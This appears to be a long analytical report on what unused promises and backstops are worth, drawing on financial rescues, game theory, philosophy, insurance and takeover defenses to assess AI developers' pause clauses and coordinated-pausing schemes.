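The two sides spent almost four months negotiating the final contract. The bank asked to end the arrangement on May 6, according to The Baseline Scenario's *More on Bank of America* (2009). International Business Times' *BofA to end $118 bln asset-guarantee deal* reports that it first hoped to leave without paying. The bank eventually paid $425 million to settle. When its chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, told Congress about the settlement on September 21, he was still calling the guarantee a "proposed agreement" (Lewis 2009).

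The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009) describes the guarantee as "never finalized" and never used. The US Department of the Treasury's *Program Purpose and Overview* (2013) puts the Treasury's share of Bank of America's payment at $276 million, and the Federal Reserve's *Bank of America* puts the Fed's share at $57 million. The government charged the bank on the grounds that it had benefited since January from the announcement that the government would share its losses.

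The Fed's share, $57 million, looks much like a fee for standing ready. The Fed would have started lending once losses on the pool reached $18 billion, which left roughly $100 billion for it to cover. A fee of 0.2 percent a year on that amount comes to about $61 million for the 111 days from January 15 to May 6. The match is only approximate, since the $57 million also covered the Fed's operational costs, according to *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, a case study of the rescue.

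The payment is still weak evidence of what the protection was worth. It came from a settlement, no court ruled on whether the bank owed anything, and the bank depended on government support, so it had reasons to keep its regulators happy. Some of the benefit probably also came from calming investors and depositors, which is an effect on behavior rather than standby value. But the bank paid after deciding it no longer needed the guarantee, so neither side can have thought the protection had been worthless just because the danger never arrived.

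### Is being protected a good in itself?

Some philosophers would say that an AI developer's pause clause makes people better off even if they have never heard of it and no model ever harms them. These people seem to get nothing from the clause, whereas Bank of America at least knew that it had a backstop.

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) offers one argument for that conclusion, starting with goods such as friendship. A friend who drives you to the hospital gives you more than someone who was going there anyway, because the friend would also have driven you on a day when it was inconvenient. That day may never come, but how he would act on it is part of what makes him your friend now. Pettit treats honesty and respect the same way. Honesty requires telling the truth even when lying would be to your advantage, and respect requires leaving people free to choose even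 when interfering would be tempting.

He insists that this differs from a high probability of good treatment. An acquaintance whose route always happens to pass your house is almost certain to give you a ride, but that doesn't make him a friend. Applied to a pause clause, the argument would be that the public has safety that would survive a change in the company's interests, and that B, the developer without a clause in the earlier example, does not provide this.

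However, Pettit's standard is harder to meet than this suggests. His *Just Freedom* (2014) discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald lets her do almost anything she likes. Pettit denies that she is free, because she depends on his continued goodwill. The public is in much the same position if a developer can withdraw its pause clause whenever it chooses. On Pettit's view, a clause that an outside body could enforce would provide the robust good, while a purely voluntary one would provide little of it, even if the developer were sincere.

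Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer raise a different objection in the debate about freedom. They hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a powerful person who is very unlikely to interfere takes away very little of it. If the same holds for safety, expected value already includes everything that matters about an unused promise, and giving extra credit for robustness counts the same value twice.

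Two countries could have the same low chance of an AI disaster, one because the law would force developers to pause and the other because dangerous models happen to be very hard to build. Pettit can say that people in the first country enjoy something extra, since they are not at anyone's mercy. That seems right about the developers' relationship to the public. But few people would accept a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe to live there, so the extra good is probably small compared with the reduction in risk.

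In *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (2019), Jonathan Herington asks whether a risk that you never learn about, and that never leads to harm, can make your life go worse. The traditional answer is no, because security helps you only by preventing harm or letting you feel safe. Herington examines one argument against that answer, which starts from the theory that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. People want to keep their health and their homes, and many also want to hold them securely. A hidden risk frustrates the second desire even if the first is satisfied.

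The argument works only for people who want security for its own sake. Someone who wants a smoke alarm purely to avoid dying in a fire has lost nothing if the alarm was broken all year and there was no fire. Most people surely care about pause clauses only because they might prevent harm. Security also lets people make long-term plans, but a clause can help with that only if they know about it and act differently because of it.

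In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argues that exposing someone to a risk of harm is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows, and that a chance of a benefit is likewise a benefit. The question matters in law because people who have breathed in a toxic substance may want compensation before they fall ill. If she is right, a promise that lowers a risk benefits people at once, and later events cannot cancel that benefit.

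Stephen Perry has argued against treating risk as harm in this way, and Thomas Rowe raises what he calls the interference objection in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021). Unlike a broken leg, the risk of one does not by itself seem to interfere with what you can do. Counting risk as harm can also inflate the total harm. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and one of them dies. If each exposure was also a harm a thousandth as bad as death, the total is as bad as two deaths, though only one person died. Finkelstein could reply that the harm of exposure is much smaller than that, but then that harm adds little to the case for an unused promise.

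The interference objection is especially strong for AI, because whether a model could help someone build a weapon is largely a fact about the model, even if nobody has established it. If no model trained in those three years could have done so, the public was never in danger from them, though it seemed to be, given what people knew. That doesn't make the promise foolish, because people have to act on the evidence they have, and a precaution can be right even if it later proves unnecessary. But this supports the clause's ex ante value, which it already had, and doesn't show that anyone's life went better because of the clause.

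### Asking the right question

Suppose a developer publishes a pause clause in January 2024 and deletes it in January 2026, and by January 2027 no dangerous model has appeared anywhere.

*Tyrie v Fletcher* is the right comparison if critics complain that the company enjoyed two years of good publicity for nothing. The company earned its goodwill if its models might have crossed the threshold in that time and the clause did not let it opt out at will. The Restatement's tests help with the second condition. They depend on the terms and on what the company knew in January 2024, so it is irrelevant that nothing triggered the clause in 2026.

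If the complaint is that deleting the clause harmed people, Lord Sumption's approach fits, and under it the deletion did no harm, because no pause would have followed had the clause stayed in force through 2026. The comparison with a charter is imperfect, since the war ended a duty that was already running, whereas a trigger would start one. But in both cases later events show what performance would have amounted to.

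Goldberg's approach is better for judging whether the company acted responsibly in deleting the clause, even though English courts reject it for damages. In January 2026 the company did not know how the year would go, and the public protection it gave up had some value that day. Because pause clauses have no market price, someone has to estimate the probabilities as they stood then, without adjusting them for the calm that followed.

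An organization that scores developers every year could use the accountants' approach. It would give credit for standing ready in 2024 and 2025, based on the risks as they looked in each year, and none for 2026. It would not withdraw the earlier credit just because nothing happened, or add a bonus for having come through safely. It should give extra credit for security as a good in itself only if the company had made itself unable to delete the clause, which this company had not done.

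## How can a promise that is never carried out change behaviour?

A pause clause may change how people act because they expect the developer to keep its word. This incentive effect, which includes deterrence, may be the clause's main benefit, but credit for standing ready leaves it out. The effect is easy to overlook because no pause happens when it works well.

### Paths nobody takes

Schelling (1960) remarked in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a successful strike may be one that never takes place. If an employer raises wages because it expects a strike, the union gets what it wanted, and the record shows a pay rise and no strike. To explain the pay rise, you have to know what the employer thought would happen if it refused.

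Game theorists draw such situations as a tree, with a branch for each choice someone could make. People follow only one path through the tree, but they choose it because of what they expect on the others. Changing what would happen on a branch can therefore change which path people take, even if no one ever takes that branch.

Threats are meant to change behaviour without being carried out. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end." The more certain people are that someone would carry out a threat, the less likely it is that anyone will have to. His later book adds that a promise costs money when it succeeds, while a threat costs money when it fails.

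A pause clause promises the public protection, but to the developer's own managers it is closer to a threat that their project will stop if the safeguards aren't ready. If the threat works, the developer pays for the safeguards but never has to pause.

### A bank run that doesn't happen

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents a model in which a promise prevents the event that would trigger it. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example of the model. A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank puts the money into projects that return $2 for every dollar after two years, but only $1 if it has to cash them in after one. It knows that 25 depositors will need their money after a year, but not which 25, so it offers everyone a choice of $1.28 after one year or about $1.81 after two.

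When only those 25 withdraw early, the bank cashes in $32 of its projects. The other $68 grows to $136, enough to pay the remaining 75 depositors $1.81 each, so they are happy to wait.

But suppose a patient depositor expects 60 people to withdraw early. Paying them would use up $76.80. The remaining $23.20 would grow to only $46.40, or $1.16 for each of the 40 who waited, so she would do better to withdraw early too and take $1.28. The tipping point is a little over 56 withdrawals. Any rumor that leads people to expect more than that will cause the run they fear, even if the bank's projects are sound.

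Now suppose the government guarantees both payments, however many people withdraw. A patient depositor will get her $1.81 by waiting, whatever the others do, so she waits. The other patient depositors reason the same way, so only 25 people withdraw, there is no run, and the guarantee pays nothing. The bank and its customers are the same as before. The guarantee changed only what a depositor would get if she waited during a run.

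The depositors have to believe the guarantee. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a government has an advantage because it can raise taxes to pay, whereas a private insurer would have to hold reserves. Their model assumes riskless projects, but they note that a real bank manager with insured depositors may make riskier loans, so insurance would probably need regulation alongside it. A pause clause could have a similar side effect if legislators relied on it and stopped watching the developer.

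The bank could also prevent the run by announcing that it will stop paying out after 25 withdrawals. Patient depositors would then know that enough money will be left for them. This is more like a pause clause, and it has no downside only if the bank knows how many people really need cash. If 30 people need it one year, the bank will turn five of them away. Similarly, a developer whose tests sometimes flag a safe model as dangerous will occasionally have to pause unnecessarily, however believable its clause is.

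### Triggers that people can influence

A promise can't deter a natural hazard such as an earthquake, though earthquake insurance may affect whether people build on a fault line.

A typical pause clause applies only if a model has a dangerous capability and the developer lacks adequate safeguards for it. Developers only partly control whether the capability emerges, because scaling up a model can produce unexpected abilities. They have much more control over the safeguards, since they can hire security staff and build protections a year before they need them. A pause clause should therefore mainly lead developers to build safeguards earlier, and may do little to keep dangerous capabilities from emerging.

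### Safeguards or a pause

Suppose a developer expects its next model to cross the threshold. It can build safeguards now at a cost of 100 and carry on when the model arrives. Without the safeguards, the clause requires a pause that would cost it 400 in lost revenue and from falling behind competitors. But the pause is not certain, because the board might waive or rewrite the clause.

If the developer puts the chance of an enforced pause at 0.3, going without safeguards has an expected cost of 0.3 × 400 = 120. Building them costs 100, so the developer builds them and the clause never comes into force. At 0.2, the expected cost of going without is 80, so the developer skips them. The decision switches at 0.25 (100 / 400), where the two costs are equal.

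Standby value rises steadily with the honour probability, but in this example the incentive effect comes all at once. If safeguards would protect the public as well as a pause would, the public has a 20 percent chance of protection at an honour probability of 0.2, because the developer builds no safeguards and will probably not pause. At 0.3, the developer builds the safeguards, so the public is certain to be protected. Raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 adds no protection. Across a whole industry the change would be smoother, since safeguards and pauses would cost each company different amounts.

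The developer also has to think that the trigger is likely. If it thinks the model has only an even chance of crossing the threshold, the expected cost of having no safeguards falls to 60 when there is a 30 percent chance of enforcement. Enforcement would have to be more than 50 percent likely to make safeguards worth building. This is one reason a clause may not lead to any earlier work if its threshold is very unlikely to be crossed.

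Making the pause longer helps only up to a point. A pause that cost 800 would make safeguards worthwhile if the probability of enforcement were above 0.125. But Schelling observed that a threat can be too large if its size makes people doubt it. If the company is half as likely to carry out a pause that costs twice as much, the longer pause adds no pressure.

The calculation also leaves out a cheaper way to avoid the pause, which is not to find that the model has crossed the threshold.

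### Would the developer really pause?

In the example, the developer is partly predicting its own behavior, so readers may fairly ask where a figure such as 0.3 could come from. In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a strict test now known as subgame perfection. A set of plans passes if everyone would still want to follow their own plan from every point the game could reach, including points it never will. You apply the test by working backward from the end of the game.

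At the end of this game, the model has crossed the threshold and the developer has no safeguards. The developer would lose 400 by pausing. It would also lose something by breaking the promise, because staff might resign, regulators might lose patience, and its managers might feel uneasy. If that loss is 150, the developer will carry on. Its managers can see that from the start, so they have no reason to build safeguards and the clause changes nothing. If the loss is 500, the developer will pause, so its managers will build the safeguards to avoid having to. A probability of 0.3 makes sense if nobody yet knows how much the developer would lose by breaking the promise, but there is a 30 percent chance that it would be more than 400.

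A published clause helps only if it makes carrying on less attractive. Schelling discusses several ways to do this. Someone making a threat can stake their reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent who has a reason to carry out the threat.

He also recommends leaving as little room for judgment as possible. If the limits are vague and someone crosses them, both sides will want to agree that the threat doesn't apply. Inside an AI company, the managers who would have to order a pause and the engineers who failed to finish the safeguards would be in this position. A clause about a visible fact, such as whether the company has passed a security audit by a certain date, would be harder to argue away than one about "hardened" targets.

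He also suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. For example, a company might delay a release by a week for each overdue security measure. If these small penalties got the measures finished on time, the company might never have to decide whether to accept a long pause.

### Intending what you would rather not do

A developer might reply that it needs no outside pressure because it sincerely intends to pause. Philosophers have long debated whether such an intention is possible.

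In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, you will receive the money hours before it is time to drink. You can keep it even if you never drink the toxin. So you already know that you will have no reason to drink it when the afternoon comes. Kavka concludes that you can't intend to do something merely because intending it would benefit you. An intention to act depends on your reasons for acting, much as a belief depends on your evidence.

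Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, found a similar problem in nuclear strategy. A country may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the country's leaders know that it would be wrong. Kavka argues that it could still be right to form the intention, because it may save a great many lives by deterring the attack, and if it does, the occasion to act on it never arises. But he also argues that leaders who were both rational and moral could not form the intention, since they would see conclusive reasons against carrying it out.

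A pause clause usually avoids the moral part of this problem, because pausing work on a dangerous model is normally the right thing to do and the main reasons against it are the company's own interests. An exception is when managers believe that a pause would hand the lead to a more careless rival. The other part of the problem remains, because it is hard to see how managers can now intend to pause if they know that they will see overwhelming reasons to carry on when the time comes.

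Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that you should drink the toxin. In his example, you and I are farmers whose crops ripen at different times, mine first. You will help me harvest only if you believe that I will then help you, but I am about to retire to Florida and will have nothing to gain by helping. If I judge each action only by its consequences from that moment on, I won't help you. You can see this, so we both harvest alone and end up worse off. Gauthier thinks I should keep an assurance if giving and keeping it leaves me better off than never having given it. By the same test, a rational person can intend to drink the toxin, and then does drink it, because a million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither.

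Threats normally fail this test, because carrying out a threat that hasn't worked leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. In 1984 Gauthier defended carrying out such threats. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) summarizes Gauthier's argument as the claim that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. In 1994 Gauthier withdrew this defence, except where the threat belongs to a wider policy that leaves you better off overall, even after counting what you lose by carrying out the threat. No such policy could include a threat that would ruin you if you carried it out.

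A pause clause can look like a good bargain in advance and still fail Gauthier's later test. Suppose it brings a developer goodwill worth 150 and has a 10 percent chance of leading to a pause that costs 400. The expected cost is only 40, but if the pause falls due, the developer will have gained 150 and lost 400, leaving it 250 worse off than if it had promised nothing. Gauthier would say that it is then rational to break the promise, and that a developer who foresees this can't sincerely make it. The promise could be sincere as part of a policy of keeping all its safety commitments if that policy had earned the developer more than 400, but not if a pause would bankrupt the developer.

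These sums include only the developer's own interests. Managers who care enough about the harm have a good reason to pause whether or not they promised to.

Even if Kavka is right, a company can avoid the problem by posting a bond or giving an outside body the power to order a pause. His puzzle rules out arranging a penalty for failing to drink the toxin, but companies face no such restriction. A company also needs these arrangements more than an individual does, because the executives who sincerely intend to pause may have left by the time the trigger occurs.

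### "We will pause if others do"

Competition makes this harder. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation where everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, A and B, with A's payoff listed first.

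| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by continuing. The same is true of B, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

Suppose instead that each developer can sign a binding agreement to pause on a fixed date if the other has signed too. If B has signed, A gets 3 by signing. If A refuses, B will continue and A gets 1. If B hasn't signed, A gets 1 either way. Signing can help A and can't hurt it, because A will never have to pause alone.

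The wording of the trigger matters, because if each developer promises to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises without either pausing. The agreement also needs enforcement, since a developer that secretly continued would get 4 instead of 3. Enforcement would matter less if the developers thought that racing ahead was dangerous for them too. If continuing while the other paused were worth only 2, each would want to pause as long as it was confident that the other would.

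*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes an industry-wide scheme in which a company pauses whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other companies also stop work on similar models. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the companies, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. Nothing would enforce a purely voluntary version, and an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law.

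A company that failed the tests would probably lose less from a shared pause than from pausing alone, because its rivals could not overtake it in the meantime. It would therefore be more willing to go through with the pause, but would also have less reason to avoid one. If the cost in the earlier example fell from 400 to 250, the chance of enforcement would have to exceed 0.4, instead of 0.25, before the company built safeguards.

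An assurance contract takes effect only if enough people join. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way, charging backers only if the project reaches its target. Backers have little to lose, but they may not bother to sign up if they expect the project to fail. To address this, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract in 1998, under which the organizer pays a bonus to those who signed if too few people sign.

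Suppose a project needs all ten members of a group to sign up. Each would pay 80 for something worth 100 to them, and the organizer promises signers a bonus of 5 each if the project falls through. Signing gains you 20 if the other nine sign and 5 if they don't, while refusing gains you nothing either way. So everybody signs, the project goes ahead and the organizer never pays the bonus. The promise prevents the failure that would trigger it, much as deposit insurance prevents bank runs.

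If the project needed only eight of the ten to contribute, you would prefer to be one of the two who benefited without contributing. An agreement among AI developers could avoid this by requiring every major developer to sign, but any one of them could then block it by refusing.

Under a 2026 proposal, individual researchers would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the leading companies, ideally including the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek, made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies. The author can't lead the effort and has offered the idea to anyone who wants to take it up.

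The author claims that the project would do some good even if the walkout never happened. An initial survey would show what keeps worried researchers from acting. The number of pledges would get more attention than another open letter, because the signers would be agreeing to a personal sacrifice. And if hardly anyone signed, that would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

The survey could well be useful whatever came of the pledge. The argument about personal sacrifice is less convincing, because the sacrifice is conditional too. A researcher who is sure that too few people will sign risks little by signing, apart from trouble if their employer finds out. Under the proposal, signers could also revoke their pledge if their circumstances changed, and they would be most tempted to do so just before the walkout began.

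The last claim is the weakest because, as the author acknowledges, researchers could have many reasons to refuse. They might lose their jobs, and those on some US work visas would then have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. A low count might show that researchers can't risk walking out, which would be little evidence about whether their employers can regulate themselves.

A bonus like Tabarrok's, perhaps from a fund that would pay the signers if the walkout did not go ahead, would probably attract more pledges. But it would also make each pledge weaker evidence of concern, since some people would sign for the money.

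## What effects have unused backstops and threats had?

On March 23, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before. The bonds of companies with good credit ratings rose by about 7.5 percent that day, adding roughly $500 billion to their value. The Fed said it could buy up to $300 billion of bonds. Some three months later, it ended up buying about $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of the market.

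The Fed's small purchase may have had a huge effect by itself, or investors may have expected the Fed to buy far more if the crisis got worse. In the second case, much of the price rise came from a promise that the Fed never had to carry out. *Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2025) uses option prices to tell these explanations apart.

### The bonds the Fed didn't buy

A put option on a bond fund with a sale price of $70 pays out only if the fund falls below $70, so what traders will pay for it depends on what they expect in bad scenarios. One can work out the probability that traders attach to each range of future prices from the prices of options with many different sale prices, though risk aversion makes bad outcomes look more likely than they are.

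In the working-paper version, Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2023) did this for three-month options on a large fund of highly rated corporate bonds, once with prices from the last trading day before the announcement and once with prices from the end of announcement day. They then matched the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the fund had a 10 percent chance of ending up below $70 before the announcement, and a 10 percent chance of ending up below $94.50 afterward. If the Fed's help never makes a bad scenario better than a good one, a fund that would have fallen to $70 without help will now fall only to $94.50. Traders therefore expected the Fed to raise the fund's price by 35 percent in that scenario.

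The 10 percent figure is invented, but the 35 percent is the estimate for a scenario in which bonds would otherwise have lost 30 percent. In a scenario where bonds would have gained 10 percent anyway, traders expected the Fed to add only about 1 percent. Overall, they expected about five times as much support if conditions worsened as in the median scenario.

Haddad and colleagues calculated how much prices would have risen if traders had expected only ordinary support in the bad scenarios. The rise would have been about 53 percent smaller. The extra help that traders expected from the Fed in a deeper crisis, which it never gave, was worth about $275 billion on the day of the announcement.

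If a dollar of buying moves prices equally in good times and bad, the estimates can also be converted into the purchases traders expected. The upper end of published estimates of that effect implies that traders expected the Fed to buy about $500 billion of bonds if prices fell by 30 percent, $80 billion if they stayed level and $16 billion if they rose by 10 percent. The Fed actually bought close to $16 billion, in a market that had by then recovered.

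Even if a dollar spent in a panic does more than a dollar spent in calm, a small, fixed purchase would explain the option prices only if each dollar raised bond values by about $200 in the worst scenarios. Other research puts the effect between 30 cents and $5. Stocks and riskier corporate bonds did not respond to the announcement, which suggests that it did not raise prices by making investors less afraid of risk in general. Traders also appeared to expect much more support in bad scenarios than in good ones, even after a deliberately large correction for the possibility that only the specialists who trade highly rated bonds had become less cautious.

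The promise may have worked as deposit insurance does in the bank-run example, by preventing the panic in which the Fed would have had to spend $500 billion. This is harder to rule out, because option prices would look much the same whether or not it was true. It affects what the promise would have cost the Fed, but either way investors had to believe that the Fed would make the purchases if needed.

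Haddad and colleagues measured the promises traders inferred, most of which the Fed had not spelled out. They also used options on Treasury bonds and on insurance against corporate default, and found that traders expected the extra help almost entirely in scenarios where the bond market had stopped working properly and prices were far below what interest rates and default risk could explain. This fits the Fed's account of why it stepped in.

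### What the promise changed later

Investors seem to have kept expecting a rescue after the Fed stopped buying corporate bonds. From 2010 until early 2020, fear of a corporate bond crash, as measured by option prices, usually rose along with fear of a stock market crash. After April 2020 this link vanished. The extra interest that highly rated companies paid to borrow fell to its lowest level in over a decade, even though stock options still implied an unusually high risk of default.

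But investors who expect a rescue may take less care over what they buy, and Haddad and colleagues cite several studies that found companies issued unusually large amounts of debt after the announcement. The promise made people less afraid of a crash, which may have encouraged borrowing that makes crashes more severe.

A promise of support can also change how people respond to later promises. When central banks in the United States, Britain and the euro area first announced large bond purchases, interest rates fell sharply, but later announcements often had almost no effect. Haddad and colleagues think investors had already taken the later purchases into account when they heard the first announcement, because they expected the central bank to do more if the economy weakened. The usual interpretation is that the purchases were becoming less effective.

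Events in March 2020 support them. The Fed announced new purchases of US government bonds that month and bought over $1 trillion of them within three weeks, yet interest rates moved far less than they had in 2008 and 2009. If bad conditions made purchases more powerful, these should have had a large effect, because the market was under extreme stress. The Bank of Canada announced its first such program the same month, and interest rates on Canadian government bonds did fall. In *Whatever It Takes*, a blog post about the research, Moreira concludes that anyone who credits the first announcement with a large benefit should also count the cost of all the later purchases it led people to expect.

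Reactions to a new announcement may be a poor measure of a pause clause's effect. If a developer publishes a fifth version of its safety framework and nobody changes their plans, the clause may be worthless, or people may have adjusted to it when they read the first version. Watching what happens when a promisor withdraws part of a commitment may be a better test. In June 2013, when the Fed signaled that it would reduce its purchases of government bonds, bond prices fell, and option prices showed that traders now expected less help from the Fed in bad scenarios too.

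### A program that never bought a bond

The Fed did buy some corporate bonds, so its promise was only partly unused. The European Central Bank (ECB) is a clearer example. In 2012 investors feared that Italy and Spain might abandon the euro and repay their debts in a weaker currency, so they charged both governments high interest. On July 26 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. On August 2 he said that it might buy government bonds, and on September 6 it published the terms of a program called Outright Monetary Transactions. The ECB set no limit in advance on how much it could buy, but purchases would come with conditions and concentrate on bonds with up to three years left to run. No government ever asked for help under the program, so the ECB bought no bonds through it.

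In *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014) measured how interest rates on government bonds changed on the day of each announcement and the day after. Other news could have moved rates on those days, so they controlled for surprises in 151 kinds of economic data release, such as inflation figures that differed from forecasts. The table shows their estimates for two-year bonds, in percentage points.

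| Announcement | Fall in Italy's rate | Fall in Spain's rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 26: "whatever it takes" | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| August 2: the ECB may buy bonds | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| September 6: terms of the program | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Total (differences due to rounding) | 1.75 | 2.09 |

Rates on German and French two-year bonds barely changed. Ten-year rates, which the program did not target, fell about half as much as two-year rates in Spain and rather less than half as much in Italy. This pattern is consistent with investors responding to the promise itself, since a general improvement in mood would probably not have followed the program's terms so closely.

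About nine tenths of the fall came before the ECB had published any terms. By contrast, *What Option Prices Tell Us About the ECB's Unconventional Monetary Policies* (Olijslager, Petersen and colleagues) found that when the ECB announced policies in general terms, markets either did not move or priced in a higher risk of a crash. It used options on the euro-dollar exchange rate, which may respond differently from Italian and Spanish debt. There are also signs that vagueness did some harm in 2012. On August 2, ten-year rates in both countries rose by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of the fall in two-year rates came the next day, perhaps because investors needed time to work out what Draghi had promised.

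At a conference in April 2014, Lim (2014), an economist at the World Bank, called the program "a central banker's fantasy come true" but questioned how well anyone could measure its effects. Controlling for 151 kinds of news doesn't rule out causes that nobody recorded. If investors expected the announcements, the estimates would also miss any effect that came before them. In the August version of their paper, Altavilla and colleagues reported results for periods of up to five days. The fall in Italian two-year rates stayed between 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points for every period longer than one day, while the fall in Spanish rates ranged from about 2.1 to 3 points. The effect therefore didn't fade within a week, though its size for Spain is uncertain.

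They also used a statistical model of the four economies to estimate that, after three years, lower rates had left output in Italy and Spain 1.5 to 2 percent higher than it would have been without the announcements. The model gave about a one in five chance that the effect was zero or negative. These estimates are much less secure than the ones for interest rates because they assume that the announcements kept two-year rates low for the full three years. Lim thought this assumption was too strong, since even actual bond purchases lose some of their effect over time.

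### Terrorism insurance, with and without a backstop

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Construction projects stalled because lenders required terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government pays part of insurers' losses if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the losses are large enough. The government has never made such a payment, yet insurers have sold the cover for more than two decades.

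The backstop may not deserve all the credit. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) notes that the same law requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, although customers don't have to buy it. Insurers have also had twenty years to recover from their losses and learn how to price the risk. The effects of the requirement and the backstop are hard to separate, because an insurer that had to offer the cover and bear every loss alone might charge an unaffordable price or leave the market.

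Congress let the law expire at the end of 2014 and renewed it about two weeks later, in January 2015, which offers a rough test of its effect. Insurers had already registered terrorism exclusions with state regulators that would apply if the law expired. According to Senator Crapo's office (*Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*), these took effect automatically and made terrorism cover effectively unavailable. BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners, reports that some borrowers technically defaulted on their loans because they lacked the insurance their lenders required, and that new financing slowed.

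Both accounts come from people campaigning to renew the law, and neither gives a count of the defaults. The lapse ended both the backstop and the requirement to offer cover, so it can't show whether insurers were responding to the loss of one or the other. But it does show that they didn't consider the backstop an empty promise, because they had prepared in writing for it to end when it had gone unused for twelve years.

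A backstop with an expiry date starts losing its effect before that date. The law now runs until the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The Senate passed its own extension on September 28 without a recorded objection. The two bills set different thresholds, so Congress still had to agree on a single text (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Insurers wanted that done by the end of 2026 because they were already negotiating policies that would run past the 2027 deadline (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

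### The shadow pill

The promises so far were meant to reassure people. Others are meant to stop an opponent, and the evidence on their effects is harder to interpret. In a hostile takeover, a bidder tries to buy a company against the wishes of its board. Many boards defend themselves with a "poison pill," which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a threshold, sometimes as low as 5 or 10 percent. Crossing the threshold would be so expensive that bidders normally stop short of it. They must then persuade either the board to accept the bid or shareholders to elect a new board that will remove the pill.

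Researchers tried for years to measure the effect of poison pills by looking at share prices when companies adopted them. If pills scared off bidders who would have paid a good price, shares should have fallen. Jarrell and Ryngaert's 1986 study of 245 adoptions found a fall too small to distinguish from zero, and later results were mixed.

Coates (2000), in *Takeover Defenses in the Shadow of the Pill*, argued that these studies compared companies that all had the same protection. A board can adopt a pill in a single day, while the law makes a bidder wait weeks before completing an offer. So once a 1985 Delaware court decision made pills lawful, nearly every company had a "shadow pill" it could adopt when a bidder appeared. An earlier draft, *The Contestability of Corporate Control* (Coates 1999), mentions several companies that had no pill when a hostile bid arrived in the 1990s. Each adopted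 one in time, and the bidder could not complete the purchase without first fighting for control of the board.

If Coates is right, the lack of difference between companies with and without pills is not evidence either way about whether pills deter bids. He did not claim that they do, and wrote that the question "remains open." There were nearly 70 hostile bids in 1995, a decade after the court decision, so some bidders must have thought they could win despite the pill. Coates disclosed that he had been a partner at the law firm generally credited with inventing the pill.

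If every company already has a shadow pill, state laws that make takeovers harder should add little. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* tested this prediction and found scant evidence that such laws had any consistent effect on companies. That result fits Coates's argument, but it would also fit if none of these defenses mattered much. Karpoff and Wittry (2023), in *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, conclude from a broad review that takeover defenses have both costs and benefits, which vary by company.

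Something similar could confuse a comparison of AI developers A and B, which have equally good records, though only A has a pause clause. B could announce a pause tomorrow, so it has a kind of shadow clause. But an unwritten power to act deters people only if they expect its owner to use it. Directors facing a hostile bidder usually want to use the pill, and everyone knows it, while a developer with a dangerous and valuable model may be very reluctant to pause.

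### Do defensive alliances prevent attacks?

In a defensive alliance, a state promises to help its ally fight if the ally is attacked. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, examined pairs of states year by year from 1816 to 1944 to see when one started a military dispute with the other. She sorted alliances by what the treaties required, whereas earlier researchers had often treated them all alike. A state was less likely to start a dispute if its target had an ally committed to defending it, and more likely to start one if its own ally had promised to join an attack or stay neutral.

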